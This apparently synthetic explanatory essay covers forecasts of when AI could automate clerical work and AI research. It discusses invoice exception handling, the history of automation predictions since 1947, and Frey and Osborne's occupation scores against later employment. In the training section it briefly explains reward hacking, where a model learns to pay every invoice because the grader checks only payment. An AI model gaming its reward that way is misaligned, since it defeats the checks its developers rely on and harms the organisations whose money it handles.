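# When AI could take over clerical work and the programming of other machines: forecasts and evidence

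## What the two forecasts claim and how they can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) now mostly means learning systems, which are programs that acquire their behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. One widely discussed forecast gives a date by which these systems could do most clerical work, the recording, checking and answering that fills many office jobs. A second gives a date by which they could build further learning systems with little human help. People have been predicting the automation of clerical work since companies bought their first office computers in the 1950s.

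The clerical forecast concerns work that employs many people. In the United States, bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks alone held about 1.6 million jobs in 2024 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*). The other forecast concerns AI research and development (AI R&D), the work of making new AI systems. The leading AI companies openly aim to automate this work (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*). If they succeed, AI could progress faster at everything else it does, including clerical work.

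### Clerical work, and one invoice

Clerical work is office work that records, checks, files, schedules, routes or answers by known procedures. Examples include a receptionist booking a patient into the next free slot, a call-centre worker changing the address on a customer's account, and an accounts clerk arranging payment of a supplier's bill. In the *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007), from the ILO, the United Nations' labour agency, the clerical group includes general and keyboard clerks, customer services clerks, clerks who record numbers and materials, and a small remainder. The Open Risk Manual's *ISCO Unit Group 4110 General Office Clerks* reproduces the definition of general office clerks, who work "according to established procedures". Accountants, managers and software developers fall outside the clerical group, so a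 forecast about "white-collar work" covers far more than a forecast about clerical work.

The ILO defines a job as a set of tasks and duties that one person performs or is meant to perform. A task is one piece of that set, such as entering a single invoice. An invoice passes through roughly these steps:

1. The clerk confirms that the document is an invoice and sorts it by supplier or department (routine).
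2. The clerk types or scans in the supplier, order number, quantities and prices (routine).
3. The clerk, or a program, compares three records: the purchase order for what the organisation agreed to buy, the receipt for what arrived, and the invoice for what the supplier wants to be paid (routine).
4. If the three agree, the organisation pays and the clerk posts the payment to the accounts (routine).
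5. If they disagree, payment stops until somebody finds out why and puts it right (exception).

Most of the difficulty is in the last step. Under Harvard University's *Hold for Match & Match Exception*, payment stops if an order of $2,500 or more has no receipt, if the supplier bills for more items than the buyer ordered (for example, seven instead of five), or if the billed price is higher than the price on the order (for example, $32 instead of $25). The buyer then amends the order or asks the supplier for a credit. Harvard allows a difference of up to $9.99 on items from outside its catalogue, so the $7 difference in its example would not stop payment for a single such item. If nobody has acted by six days before the bill is due, the hold goes to a more senior approver, who can override it.

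Other offices set different limits. Virginia Tech's *Procedure 20310f* (2023) lets the accounts office pay an overcharge of up to $100 per line without approval. For a larger overcharge, the office must get written approval and note it on the invoice. Construction invoices need approval for any overcharge. Ohio State University's *Match Exception Process* lists duplicate invoices, the wrong supplier on the order and typing mistakes among its exceptions. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, clerks usually correct small errors themselves and take major discrepancies to senior staff.

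At Ohio State University, ordinary software already does the comparing, and a person steps in only when the match fails. Because these exceptions can take longer than matches, the share of invoices a machine handles can overstate the share of the work it does. In a hypothetical office with 100 invoices, 90 match and take a minute each, while ten are exceptions and take 20 minutes each. The office spends 90 minutes on the matches and 200 on the exceptions, so a system that handled all the matches would process 90% of the invoices but save only 31% of the office's time.

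### How a learning system picks up such work

A programmer can write a rule that stops payment if the price exceeds the order by more than $100, but nobody can write out every rule for reading a confused email from a supplier. Learning systems avoid this problem by learning from examples. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build them. Each system is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In pre-training, developers feed it an immense amount of text and other material, much of it from the internet. A language model learns at this stage by predicting what comes next, and the training program adjusts the connections slightly after each wrong prediction. Much of what people write is office writing, such as letters, forms and manuals, so the model learns the general form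 of clerical work without anyone setting out to teach it.

Developers then train the model further on chosen examples. For invoice processing, these could be past invoices and what the clerk did with each one. The model learns to imitate the clerk, including the clerk's mistakes.

Imitation alone does not reward a model for completing a task, so developers add reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people across the industry that supplies this training, describe how it works. The model gets a task and a set of actions it can take, such as clicking buttons or running code. It makes an attempt, a grader (usually automatic) scores it, and the training program makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. The first tasks were in coding and mathematics, but companies now also build practice versions of office software in which a model files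 expense reports, makes spreadsheet tables or updates customer records.

The tasks have to be hard but still possible for the model. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, the model can't learn from the scores what to do differently. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The grader also has to be sound. If it checks only whether the supplier got paid, the model will learn to pay every invoice, including the wrong ones. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the interviewees named resistance to it as the most important quality of a good practice task.

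Both forecasts are mainly about agents. An agent is a model that can take many steps in a row to finish a task, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or an accounting program.

### The stages of building a learning system

AI R&D also has several parts, and only some of them are programming. The table follows Chan and colleagues' stages but splits the stage of running experiments into small trials and the full training run.

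| Stage | What people do | Programming? |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Propose changes, such as a new training method, and choose which to try | No |
| Code and data | Write and debug the code for an experiment; collect or generate data | Mostly |
| Experiment | Run the code, often across many machines, and watch for failures | Partly |
| Training run | Train the full-sized model for weeks or months and step in when something goes wrong | Partly |
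| Judgement of results | Decide whether the change helped and what to try next | Little, apart from scripts for charts and statistics |

An AI that wrote all the code still couldn't build AI on its own. People would have to choose which ideas to try, decide whether results were real, and make judgements during large training runs. As machines take over more of the coding, people may also spend more of their time checking that the experiments were the right ones. This is why forecasts such as AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model set separate milestones for coding and for research.

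### Four claims and two dates

Suppose a software company announces that AI can do accounts-payable work. In a modest reading, this could mean that AI can do one task, matching an order, a receipt and an invoice correctly, say, 95 times in 100. A stronger reading is that AI can do the whole job for months without a person checking each step, including handling disputed bills, calls to suppliers and the error that nobody notices until the audit. Some listeners will take the announcement to mean that AI already does most of this work in banks, hospitals and building firms, and others will take it to mean that clerks are losing their jobs.

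None of these follows from the one before. A system may manage nine tenths of a clerk's tasks and still need a person to do the rest. Even if a system could do the whole job, employers may take years to connect it to their records and trust it with their money. Bengio and colleagues note that small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise and computing infrastructure to adopt AI. Even wide use may not reduce employment. Firms can manage with fewer people if they want the same amount of processing as before, but if lower costs lead them to want much more, they may keep their staff or hire more.

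Employment can also fall before AI can do anyone's whole job. A tool that halves the time each invoice takes lets an office run with fewer clerks, even though the remaining clerks still do things the tool cannot.

These claims correspond to two kinds of date. The capability date is the date by which some AI system could do the work to a stated standard, whether or not anyone uses it. The adoption date is the date by which AI actually does a stated share of the work in the economy. A capability forecast that leaves out the success rate, the cost and the amount of human checking can come true on almost any date. An adoption forecast needs to specify how the work is measured, since in the invented office above AI does most of the work if it is counted in invoices but not if it is counted in hours.

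### What a forecast is, and what should move it

Chan and colleagues report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028. A single date like this is hard to score because it doesn't show how likely the forecaster thinks other dates are, such as 2027 or 2035. A fuller forecast gives probabilities for a range of dates. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance that AI can do most clerical work by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2033 and 80% by the end of 2050, leaving 20% for later or never.

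The median forecast, here the end of 2033, is the date that the forecaster thinks is as likely to be too early as too late. Two people can share a median and still disagree widely, for example if one is confident of the early 2030s and the other spreads the probability over a century. If the median date passes without the predicted event, that does not refute the forecast, because the forecaster gave this a 50% chance of happening.

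A forecaster's median also moves later as time passes without the event, even if there is no other news. If F(y) is the probability that the event has happened by the end of year y, the median is the year in which F reaches one half. When year t ends without the event, the forecaster has to drop the probability placed on the years up to t and scale up the rest. The new median is the year in which the old F reaches (1 + F(t))/2. If the event has not happened by the end of 2028, the median of the forecaster above moves to the point where the old F reaches 55%, somewhat after 2033. A small move to a later date may therefore reflect only the passage of time, but a large move, or any move to an earlier date, needs some other reason.

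A reason to prefer the early dates should be evidence that would be more likely if they were right than if the late ones were. One source is trends measured over several years, which forecasters extend into the future, as they do with METR's measure of how long a task AI can finish. The result depends on whether the causes of past growth persist. Another source is tests, which score an AI system's answers to a set of tasks. They bear directly on what the system can do, but they can overstate its ability. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between tests and real work, partly because some test questions turn up in the training data and partly because test tasks don't reproduce the incomplete information and shifting demands of a real office. Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate and later measures of exposure rest on judgements about which tasks AI could affect, and they give no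 firm date.

Trials compare people who have AI tools with people who do not, so they measure how much the tools help workers rather than whether the tools could replace them. Records of use come closest to measuring the adoption date. Employment figures are relevant to the last of the four claims, but they arrive late and change for many reasons besides AI, such as interest rates or the relocation of work abroad. Chan and colleagues think test scores are a poor guide to how much of their AI R&D companies have automated. They propose that companies track how researchers spend their time, how many researchers they employ, and what share of R&D spending goes to capital such as computers.

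Forecasters can also say in advance what would change their minds. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, skilled general forecasters gave an 8% chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a 20% chance. The general forecasters raised their estimate to 18% when asked to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

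### Why the forecasts are linked, and why they can come apart

That study concerns the main link between the two dates. If AI systems take over much of AI R&D, many copies can work in parallel, day and night, to produce better systems, which then do the research better still. The models would also improve at reading invoices and writing to suppliers, so the clerical capability date would be earlier. Anyone who expects automated AI R&D in a few years should therefore consider an early clerical date more likely than someone who does not.

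The size of the speed-up depends on what else holds research back. Experiments need computing power, which AI researchers cannot get by thinking faster, and it can take a long time to learn whether a new method really improved a model. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about how large the speed-up would be. There is also a weaker link in the other direction, from office work to AI research. Office customers provide revenue, and without it companies may cut the spending on computers that has driven much of the progress so far.

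The two dates can differ because some work is easier to check than other work. A computer can run a piece of code, test it in seconds, reset and let the model try again. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that older software automated what people could specify, while learning systems automate what they can verify. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, he writes that a model can practise a task only if it is possible to restart the task, repeat it many times efficiently and reward the result. Wei makes a stronger claim in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily the result can be verified. This is persuasive as a rule of thumb, though verifiability has no unit of measurement. Writing a letter to an angry supplier does poorly on all three of Karpathy's conditions. It may take weeks to learn whether the letter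 worked, and the right answer may depend on an informal arrangement between two managers.

However, programming and office work differ only in degree in how easily their results can be checked. Plenty of office work has a checkable result, such as a matched invoice or a balanced ledger, and one founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed expected office training tasks to multiply for this reason. Code can pass every test and still be badly designed. Developers are also working on tasks that are hard to check. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Will Brown described how to train agents on work that people can judge only afterwards, with no scoring rule written in advance. Ease of checking suggests an early date for programming and routine clerical tasks and a later one for clerical exceptions and the choice of research ideas, so it does not settle which of the two forecasts should come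 true first.

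## Office computers and the first forecasts, 1947 to 1986

Forecasts that computers would replace both clerks and programmers are almost as old as computers. In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk to the London Mathematical Society, the British mathematician Alan Turing discussed the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), an electronic computer that he had designed but nobody had yet built. The word "computer" still usually meant a person who did calculations for a living. Turing estimated that the ACE would do the work of about 10,000 such people and expected large-scale calculation by hand to die out.

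In the lecture, reprinted in *The Essential Turing* (2004), Turing divided the people who would work with the machine into servants and masters. The servants would do largely clerical work, feeding in cards and assembling data, until instruments replaced them. For example, a device that traced a curve could read values straight from it, so nobody would have to read them off and punch them on cards. The masters would write the "instruction tables", now called programs. Turing thought machines could replace the masters too, because once a technique became stereotyped, someone could write instructions that let the machine carry it out. He gave no date, and he warned that the masters might protect their jobs by surrounding their work with mystery.

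Turing also expected most of the ACE's work to consist of problems too large for anyone to attempt by hand, and he thought that preparing them would take a great many able mathematicians. In the same lecture, he therefore predicted that machines would take over the routine part of programming and that demand for people to do the rest would grow. He wanted a machine that could learn from experience, partly by altering its own instructions, but very few of the computers that offices bought over the next four decades did anything like this.

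### Three forecasts for clerks

By early 1958 American organisations had installed about 1,000 medium-sized and large computers. A medium-sized one rented for about $7,500 a month and a large one for at least $25,000. Some people feared that these machines would displace much of the clerical workforce. *Automation and Employment Opportunities for Officeworkers* (Paschell and Willis, 1958), a careers bulletin of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, found little evidence that this had happened by then.

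Paschell and Willis expected computers to displace many of the clerks who sorted and filed records or operated adding, billing, bookkeeping and addressing machines. They expected secretaries, receptionists, complaint clerks and bill collectors to be the least affected, because their jobs required judgement or contact with people. They also counted stenographers, who took dictation, among the safer jobs. Dictating machines had existed for years, yet the number of stenographers had kept growing rapidly.

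The bulletin explains in unusual detail why the change would be slow. A company could spend many months deciding whether to buy a computer, and after ordering one it had to plan for it and train staff. Most companies then ran the old and new systems in parallel for several months, sometimes for more than a year, while clerks still did all or part of the computer's work. Paschell and Willis therefore expected no extensive effects for several years, and plenty of openings even for file clerks in the early 1960s. In the longer run, they expected computers to take over more and more clerical work, but clerical employment to keep growing, only more slowly.

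Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, was much bolder. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes Simon's 1960 essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?". Simon predicted that in "much less than twenty-five years", and so before 1985, it would be technically possible to substitute machines for every human function in organisations. He expected machines to match the brain's problem-solving within about ten years, and thought that eyes, hands and legs would take longer to replace.

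Simon did not conclude that offices would be empty by 1985. He argued that how firms used machines would depend on comparative advantage, not just on what the machines could do. Suppose a computer does arithmetic 1,000 times as fast as a bookkeeper but takes dictation only 100 times as fast as a stenographer. An hour of computer time then saves 1,000 hours of bookkeeping or 100 hours of dictation. If bookkeepers and stenographers earn the same, the firm saves ten times as much by using the computer for bookkeeping. Simon concluded that in such a case the number of bookkeepers per thousand employees would fall and the number of stenographers would rise, even though the computer was better at both jobs.

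This argument depends on computer time being scarce. If an hour of it costs less than 100 hours of a stenographer's wages, and the firm can buy as many hours as it wants, the firm will use the computer for dictation as well. Comparative advantage explains which jobs machines take first, but it doesn't guarantee that people will keep the rest at their old wages. Five years later, in 1965, Simon dropped the distinction between kinds of work and wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do (quoted in Gorelik, 2026, *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"*).

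By the 1980s office automation meant word processors and desktop computers, and economists could try to calculate its effects. Leontief and Duchin published a forecast in 1986 that used input-output analysis, a method that traces what each industry buys from the others. In its simplest form the calculation has two steps:

1. Find the output x that each industry must produce to satisfy final demand y. If the table A records how much each industry needs from every other per unit of output, then x = (I − A)⁻¹y, where I is the identity matrix.
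2. Multiply x by a second table, L, of the labour that each industry needs from each occupation per unit of output. The result, Lx, is the number of workers needed in each occupation.

Automation enters the calculation through changes in A and L. If word processors halve the typing time per insurance policy, for example, the typists' entry for the insurance industry falls by half, while the industries that make computers have to produce more. Leontief and Duchin concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000, but they expected clerical work to shrink as a share of employment. In their scenario of rapid adoption, that share fell from about 18% in 1978 to about 11% in 2000. The method keeps the accounts consistent, but the forecaster has to assume how fast offices will adopt the machines and how many more documents they will produce once documents cost less.

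### What happened to clerical employment

Clerical workers grew from one in 20 American workers in 1910 to one in eight in 1950. The table shows what happened after computers arrived. The 1958 figures are from Paschell and Willis, those for 1960 and 1980 are from Bureau of Labor Statistics economist Riche (1982), and the later ones are from the Bureau's household survey.

| Year | Clerical workers | Share of employment |
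|---|---|---|
| 1958 | over 9 million | about 14% |
| 1960 | about 10 million | about 15% |
| 1980 | over 18 million | about 19% |
| 2000 | about 18.7 million | about 14% |
| 2022 | about 16 million | about 10% |

The share fell between 1980 and 2000 partly because statisticians moved cashiers from the clerical group to sales in 1983. The broad pattern does not depend on this change.

Clerical employment grew by about 3% a year between 1960 and 1980, decades for which people had predicted mass displacement. The milder forecast of slower growth also looked doubtful, because the clerical share of employment rose by about two percentage points a decade, not much less than in the 1950s. The number of clerks was about the same in 2000 as in 1980, and by 2022 it had fallen. Paschell and Willis correctly predicted the long-run direction but gave no date, and a reader in 1980 could reasonably have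 concluded that they were wrong. Leontief and Duchin also predicted the direction correctly, but their scenario of rapid adoption was too fast. Its 11% clerical share would have meant about 15 million clerks among the 135 million people at work in 2000, nearly 4 million fewer than there were.

The growth up to 1980 happened mainly because cheaper record-keeping led organisations to keep more records. Paschell and Willis had already reported in 1958 that employers were buying computers partly to handle more complex data and to get additional, more timely reports. Whether this effect is strong enough to save jobs depends on how much demand for records responds to their cost. Let a be the hours of clerical labour per record and Q the number of records, so that total labour is aQ. If labour is the whole cost of a record, and Q is proportional to a^(−ε), where ε measures how strongly demand responds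 to cost, then total labour is proportional to a^(1−ε). If a halves and ε is 1.5, organisations keep 2.8 times as many records and need 41% more labour. If ε is 0.5, they keep 1.4 times as many and need 29% less. Nobody measured ε for office records as a whole, but the table would fit a high value that later fell as offices came to have all the records they wanted.

The forecasts were more accurate about particular tasks. Machines did take over most filing, billing and routine calculation. As Paschell and Willis had expected, computers at first created more work for keypunch operators, who punched data into cards. The operators lost that work when people began to enter data directly at a terminal. The United States had about a million typists in 1980 and well under 100,000 in 2022.

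The forecasts were most clearly wrong about stenographers. Paschell and Willis expected more of them, and so did Simon in his example, yet the job has almost vanished from ordinary offices. Economist Writing Every Day's *Automation report from 1958* attributes the bulletin's error to the personal computer and the internet, which its authors did not foresee. Managers began to type their own letters, so no machine had to become as good as a stenographer at taking dictation. A forecast based on which of an occupation's tasks a machine could do can easily miss this kind of change. Most of the new computer jobs that the bulletin listed, including tape librarian and card-to-tape converter operator, have also disappeared, with programmers the major exception.

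### Programmers and automatic programming

According to Paschell and Willis, the United States had only "several thousand" programmers in 1958. Each analysed a problem, drew a chart of the steps, wrote hundreds or thousands of instructions and then tested the program. Some companies also employed coding clerks, who converted the instructions into the machine's own code. A complete program could take from a few months to more than a year.

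Machines were already taking over part of this work, through what people then called automatic programming. The main tool was the compiler, a program that translates statements people can read into machine instructions. To calculate a worker's pay, a programmer without a compiler had to tell the machine to fetch the hours from one place in memory, fetch the hourly rate from another, multiply them and store the result in a third. With a compiler, the programmer could write one line that set pay equal to hours times rate. The compiler chose the instructions and kept track of where each number was stored.

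Compilers automated much of what people called "programming" in the early 1950s. Paschell and Willis thought that such tools might reduce the need for some types of programmer and require others to be better qualified. They still expected employment to grow in the long run, as more organisations bought computers. Simon, by contrast, wrote in his 1960 essay that it was more likely that "the programming occupation will become extinct" than that it would become all-powerful, because computers would increasingly program themselves (quoted by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, reproduced in Willison 2025).

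The designers of COBOL, an English-like business programming language developed in 1959 and 1960, hoped it would let inexperienced people program. Gorelik points out that managers never took up writing it. But more people did start programming as it became easier, and Ng says the move from punched cards to keyboards in the 1960s had the same effect.

By 2000 official statistics listed about 700,000 computer programmers and about as many software developers, so the occupation had grown at least a hundredfold since 1958. In these statistics a programmer writes code to someone else's design, while a developer also works out what the software should do. Gorelik reports that by 2019 the number of programmers had fallen to 425,000 and the number of developers had risen to 1.71 million. Gorelik's figure of 121,200 programmers for 2024 comes from a different official series, so it can't be compared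 directly with the 2019 figure.

Simon was therefore partly right about the narrow occupation, though the change came several decades later than he predicted, and badly wrong about the broad one. The algebra for clerical records applies here too, but demand seems to have responded much more strongly. An office can run out of records that it wants to keep, but every improvement in computers made new kinds of software possible. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra recalled in his 1972 lecture *The Humble Programmer* that many people had thought programming was hard only because programs had to fit into feeble machines, so they expected more powerful machines to remove the problem. Instead, people used those machines to attempt much larger programs.

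### How far the record applies to systems that learn

Gorelik argues that every ten or fifteen years since 1959 someone has announced the end of programmers, and that each time the new tool took over a chore while the number of people who program went up. The examples include COBOL, Simon's thinking machines, James Martin's 1981 book *Application Development Without Programmers*, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project of 1982, and a 1987 Israeli newspaper article that called programming a profession with no future. Gorelik accepts that AI now writes the code, but maintains that people will still have to decide what a program should do and answer for that decision.

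The boldest forecasts of the period repeatedly failed, but some more careful forecasters were right. Paschell and Willis expected more programmers. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, Burck (1964) told *Fortune* readers that history would remember the computer for sustaining economic growth, not for mass unemployment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that fears of computers prompted congressional hearings and a presidential commission in the 1950s and 1960s, then faded when growth picked up and unemployment fell to 3.5%.

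Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating a chance from a short record, puts a rough number on the argument. If something has failed to happen on all n occasions so far, the rule gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that it will happen on the next. If Gorelik's examples count as five failures, the next such forecast has a one in seven chance of coming true, or about 14%, which is low but far from negligible. The rule assumes that the next forecast has the same underlying chance of success as the earlier ones, and the disagreement is over whether that holds for forecasts about learning systems.

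Compilers and report generators carried out instructions, so people still had to specify what the program should do. The tools' failure to take over that work is weak evidence about a system that can learn from examples how people turn a vague request into a specification. Someone who expects automated programming by 2030 and someone who expects it in 2100 would both have predicted that the computers of 1985 could not do it, so the failures give little help in choosing between their dates.

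Langlois's explanation of the clerical record has a similar limit. He distinguishes variation within a known menu, such as which processor a customer wants in a new computer, from variation that nobody has listed in advance. Ordinary software handles the first kind cheaply. The second kind goes to people, because simplifying a machine's surroundings usually costs less than making the machine flexible. Langlois therefore expected, in 2002, that building narrow machines would continue to make economic sense. This fits the invoice office well, where software matches the records and a clerk deals with the exceptions. But a general language model changes the costs on which the argument depends, because its developers pay for flexibility once, in training, and can spread the expense over millions of users with different tasks.

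Growing demand can raise employment as a falls only while each record or program still needs some human time. If a reaches zero, total labour, aQ, is zero however large Q becomes. Every tool between 1947 and 1986 left the value of a well above zero, so the job growth that followed is good evidence about partial automation but almost none about complete automation.

The record justifies less trust in confident dates from experts. In 1957 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. According to the blog Conversable Economist, a computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997, 40 years after the prediction, but the delay does not prove later optimism wrong. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for a philanthropic foundation, placed the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, so it is hard to justify correcting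 every later forecast for the same degree of over-optimism.

The evidence about adoption applies better to AI today, because it concerns offices rather than how machines work. A company can now rent an AI system without waiting for a room full of equipment, so one of the delays of 1958 has largely gone. The company still has to check whether the system pays the right suppliers. The obvious way is to keep the clerks working alongside it for some months and compare the results, as Paschell and Willis described.

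## Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate and later measures of exposure

Simon and the other early forecasters considered office jobs a few at a time. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, scored 702 American occupations by a single method. They estimated that 47% of employment was in occupations at high risk of "computerisation", their term for the automation of jobs by computer-controlled equipment.

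Economists had usually assumed that computers would replace people only in routine tasks, because a programmer has to write down the rules. Frey and Osborne thought that learning systems had removed this limit. In 2004 two economists had cited a left turn against oncoming traffic as too complicated to write rules for, and six years later Google announced that it had self-driving cars. Frey and Osborne concluded that, with enough data, it was already largely possible to automate almost any task outside three "bottlenecks": perceiving and handling objects in untidy surroundings, creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

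### How the study produced its scores

1. Frey and Osborne took descriptions of occupations from O\*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor that records the tasks and abilities each occupation involves. After they matched it to official job statistics and dropped occupations without data, 702 occupations with 138 million jobs remained.
2. Together with a group of machine learning researchers, they read the descriptions of 70 occupations. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought current equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They chose the 70 about which they felt most confident. Data entry keyers and file clerks got a 1, and lawyers and nurses got a 0.
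3. They picked nine O\*NET ratings to stand for the bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces stood for perception and handling. Originality and fine arts stood for creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stood for social intelligence.
4. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, to predict the 70 labels from the nine ratings.
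5. They applied the classifier to all 702 occupations and added up the jobs in those that scored above 0.7.

The classifier converts an occupation's nine ratings into one number, f, and then converts f into a probability, P = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). An f of 0 gives 50%, an f of 2 gives 88% and an f of 4 gives 98%. To find f, Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes here that occupations with similar ratings have similar values of f. Bookkeeping clerks, for example, had no label, so their score depends on how closely their ratings resemble those of labelled occupations. If no labelled occupation is similar, the method gives a probability close to 50%. A score near 50% can therefore mean that the evidence is mixed or that there is hardly any.

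To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labelled occupations and compared its predictions with the labels of the other half, over 100 random splits. It scored an occupation labelled automatable higher than one labelled not automatable about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern in the nine ratings, but not that they were correct. If the group was wrong about what machines could do, the classifier extended the error to the other 632 occupations.

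Some of the classifier's scores also conflicted with the labels. Waiters were labelled 0 but scored 0.94, and surveyors were labelled 1 but scored 0.38. Frey and Osborne treated such cases as corrections of likely labelling mistakes, but the nine ratings could just as well be missing something important.

### Clerks, programmers and "a decade or two"

Occupations mostly scored high if they were rated as needing little originality or social skill, as most clerical jobs were. None of the nine ratings measures how difficult an occupation's paperwork is. Data entry keyers scored 0.99, bookkeeping clerks 0.98 and general office clerks 0.96. Customer service representatives scored only 0.55, and supervisors of office staff 0.014.

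Computer programmers scored 0.48 and developers of applications 0.042. Computer and information research scientists, the nearest category to people who invent new learning systems, scored 0.015. These scores fit badly with the paper's discussion of software, where Frey and Osborne wrote that software engineers' work might soon be largely computerisable, and that algorithms might eventually learn from big databases of code to write programs to a person's specification. This is close to what language models later did. The low scores probably reflect the originality that O\*NET attributes to developers, which the classifier treated as protection against computerisation.

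Frey and Osborne wrote that machines could take over the high-risk jobs "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", which would mean by 2023 or 2033. They suggested reading the scores as a rough timeline. Machines would take over most office, transport and factory jobs in a first wave, and automation would then slow until engineers overcame the remaining bottlenecks.

A score of 0.98 is the classifier's confidence that an occupation belongs with those labelled automatable. That label has no deadline, so the score does not mean a 98% chance of automation by 2033. Frey and Osborne gave at most a rough date for when machines could do the work. They did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, or when, because that depends on wages, equipment prices, regulation and public acceptance.

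### The reply that jobs are bundles of tasks

The best-known reply is *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016). They argued that people with the same job title do different things, and that many "high-risk" occupations include much work that is hard to automate. They therefore used a survey of what individual workers do. They found that an average of 9% of jobs across 21 countries were automatable, from 6% in South Korea to 12% in Austria.

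The estimate can fall this far without any change in what machines can do. Suppose 100 clerks share a job title, and the official description lists only matching, data entry, posting and filing, all of which a machine can do. A survey then finds that most of the clerks also settle disputes and train colleagues.

| Clerks | Share of their week a machine could do | Above a 70% threshold? |
|---|---|---|
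| 10 | 100% | Yes |
| 50 | 60% | No |
| 40 | 40% | No |

Researchers would count all 100 jobs as at risk if they scored the occupation by its description, but only ten if they scored each worker. Either way, a machine could do 56% of the clerks' hours. An employer who automated those hours and shared out the rest among 44 clerks could cut 56 jobs, so the lower estimate would miss most of the possible job losses.

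Arntz and colleagues were right that an occupation's description is a poor guide to what each worker does. Their 9% is a better estimate than Frey and Osborne's 47% of the share of existing jobs a machine could take over entirely, but a poor estimate of how many fewer people employers might need, because employers can reorganise work. Frey and Osborne had acknowledged part of the problem, noting that their method ignores cases in which a machine takes over some tasks and frees workers for others.

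### The scores against employment in 2025

The table compares the 2013 scores with the number of jobs in 2010 and 2025. Frey and Osborne used the 2010 job mix. The 2010 figures come from the archived government table *Employment by occupation* and the 2025 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Total employment grew by 19% between 2010 and 2025.

| Occupation | 2013 score | Jobs in 2010 | Jobs in 2025 | Change |
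|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 0.99 | over 200,000 | 132,000 | down by over a third |
| Tellers | 0.98 | 560,000 | 339,000 | −39% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 0.98 | 1.90 million | 1.53 million | −19% |
| General office clerks | 0.96 | 2.95 million | 2.60 million | −12% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | 2.19 million | 2.67 million | +22% |
| Insurance claims adjusters and examiners | 0.98 | 280,000 | 376,000 | +34% |
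| Accountants and auditors | 0.94 | 1.22 million | 1.60 million | +31% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 0.94 | 256,000 | 405,000 | +58% |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | 363,000 | 111,000 | −69% |
| Software developers | 0.04 (applications), 0.13 (systems) | 913,000 | 1.72 million | +88% |

Within clerical work, the scores predicted changes in employment fairly well. The four clerical occupations with high scores all shrank while the economy added jobs, and customer service, which had a middling score, grew. Outside clerical work, the labelling group had given claims adjusters, accountants and paralegals a 1, but all three occupations grew faster than total employment. Employment fell most among programmers, whom the classifier had placed in the middle. Statisticians revised the job categories during these years, so some of that fall may be due to programmers being reclassified as developers.

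Even the clerical decline is weak evidence for the study's reasoning, because it began before learning systems could do much office work. Emily Rolen, an economist at BLS, told the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) that productivity-raising technology had held down demand for office workers through several rounds of projections. TechInformed reported that for data entry, BLS names AI among the causes, along with mobile data capture and software that reads printed text.

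The United States still had 1.5 million bookkeeping clerks in 2025, so "a decade" was wrong as a forecast of adoption. It could still have been right as a forecast of capability, which is better judged by how well AI performs on real office tasks than by employment figures.

### Ratings for language models

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers began to rate tasks by their exposure to language models specifically. Frey and Osborne had asked whether a machine could do everything in a job. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock instead asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. An occupation's exposure is then the share of its tasks that pass this test.

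BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains the three versions of this measure. The first counts only tasks that a language model could speed up by itself. The second also counts tasks that would need extra software built around the model, and the third gives those tasks half weight. If three of an occupation's ten tasks need only the model and four need extra software, its exposure is 30% in the first version, 70% in the second and 50% in the third. Human experts and the language model GPT-4 both rated the tasks.

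An exposure of 90% could therefore mean that AI saves a worker only 45% of the week, if every task takes equal time and AI exactly halves the time for nine tasks in ten. The saving could be much larger, since halving the time is only the minimum for a task to count as exposed, but the rating is the same whether a task is done twice as fast or no longer needs a person.

In 2025 the ILO published a global index of exposure to generative AI, which is AI that produces text, images and other content. Its researchers scored nearly 30,000 tasks by combining human judgements with ratings by AI. They found that about a quarter of the world's workers were in occupations with some exposure, and 3.3% were in the most exposed group. Clerical occupations had the highest exposure. The researchers expected most exposed jobs to change rather than disappear, because nearly all of those jobs include tasks that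 still need a person.

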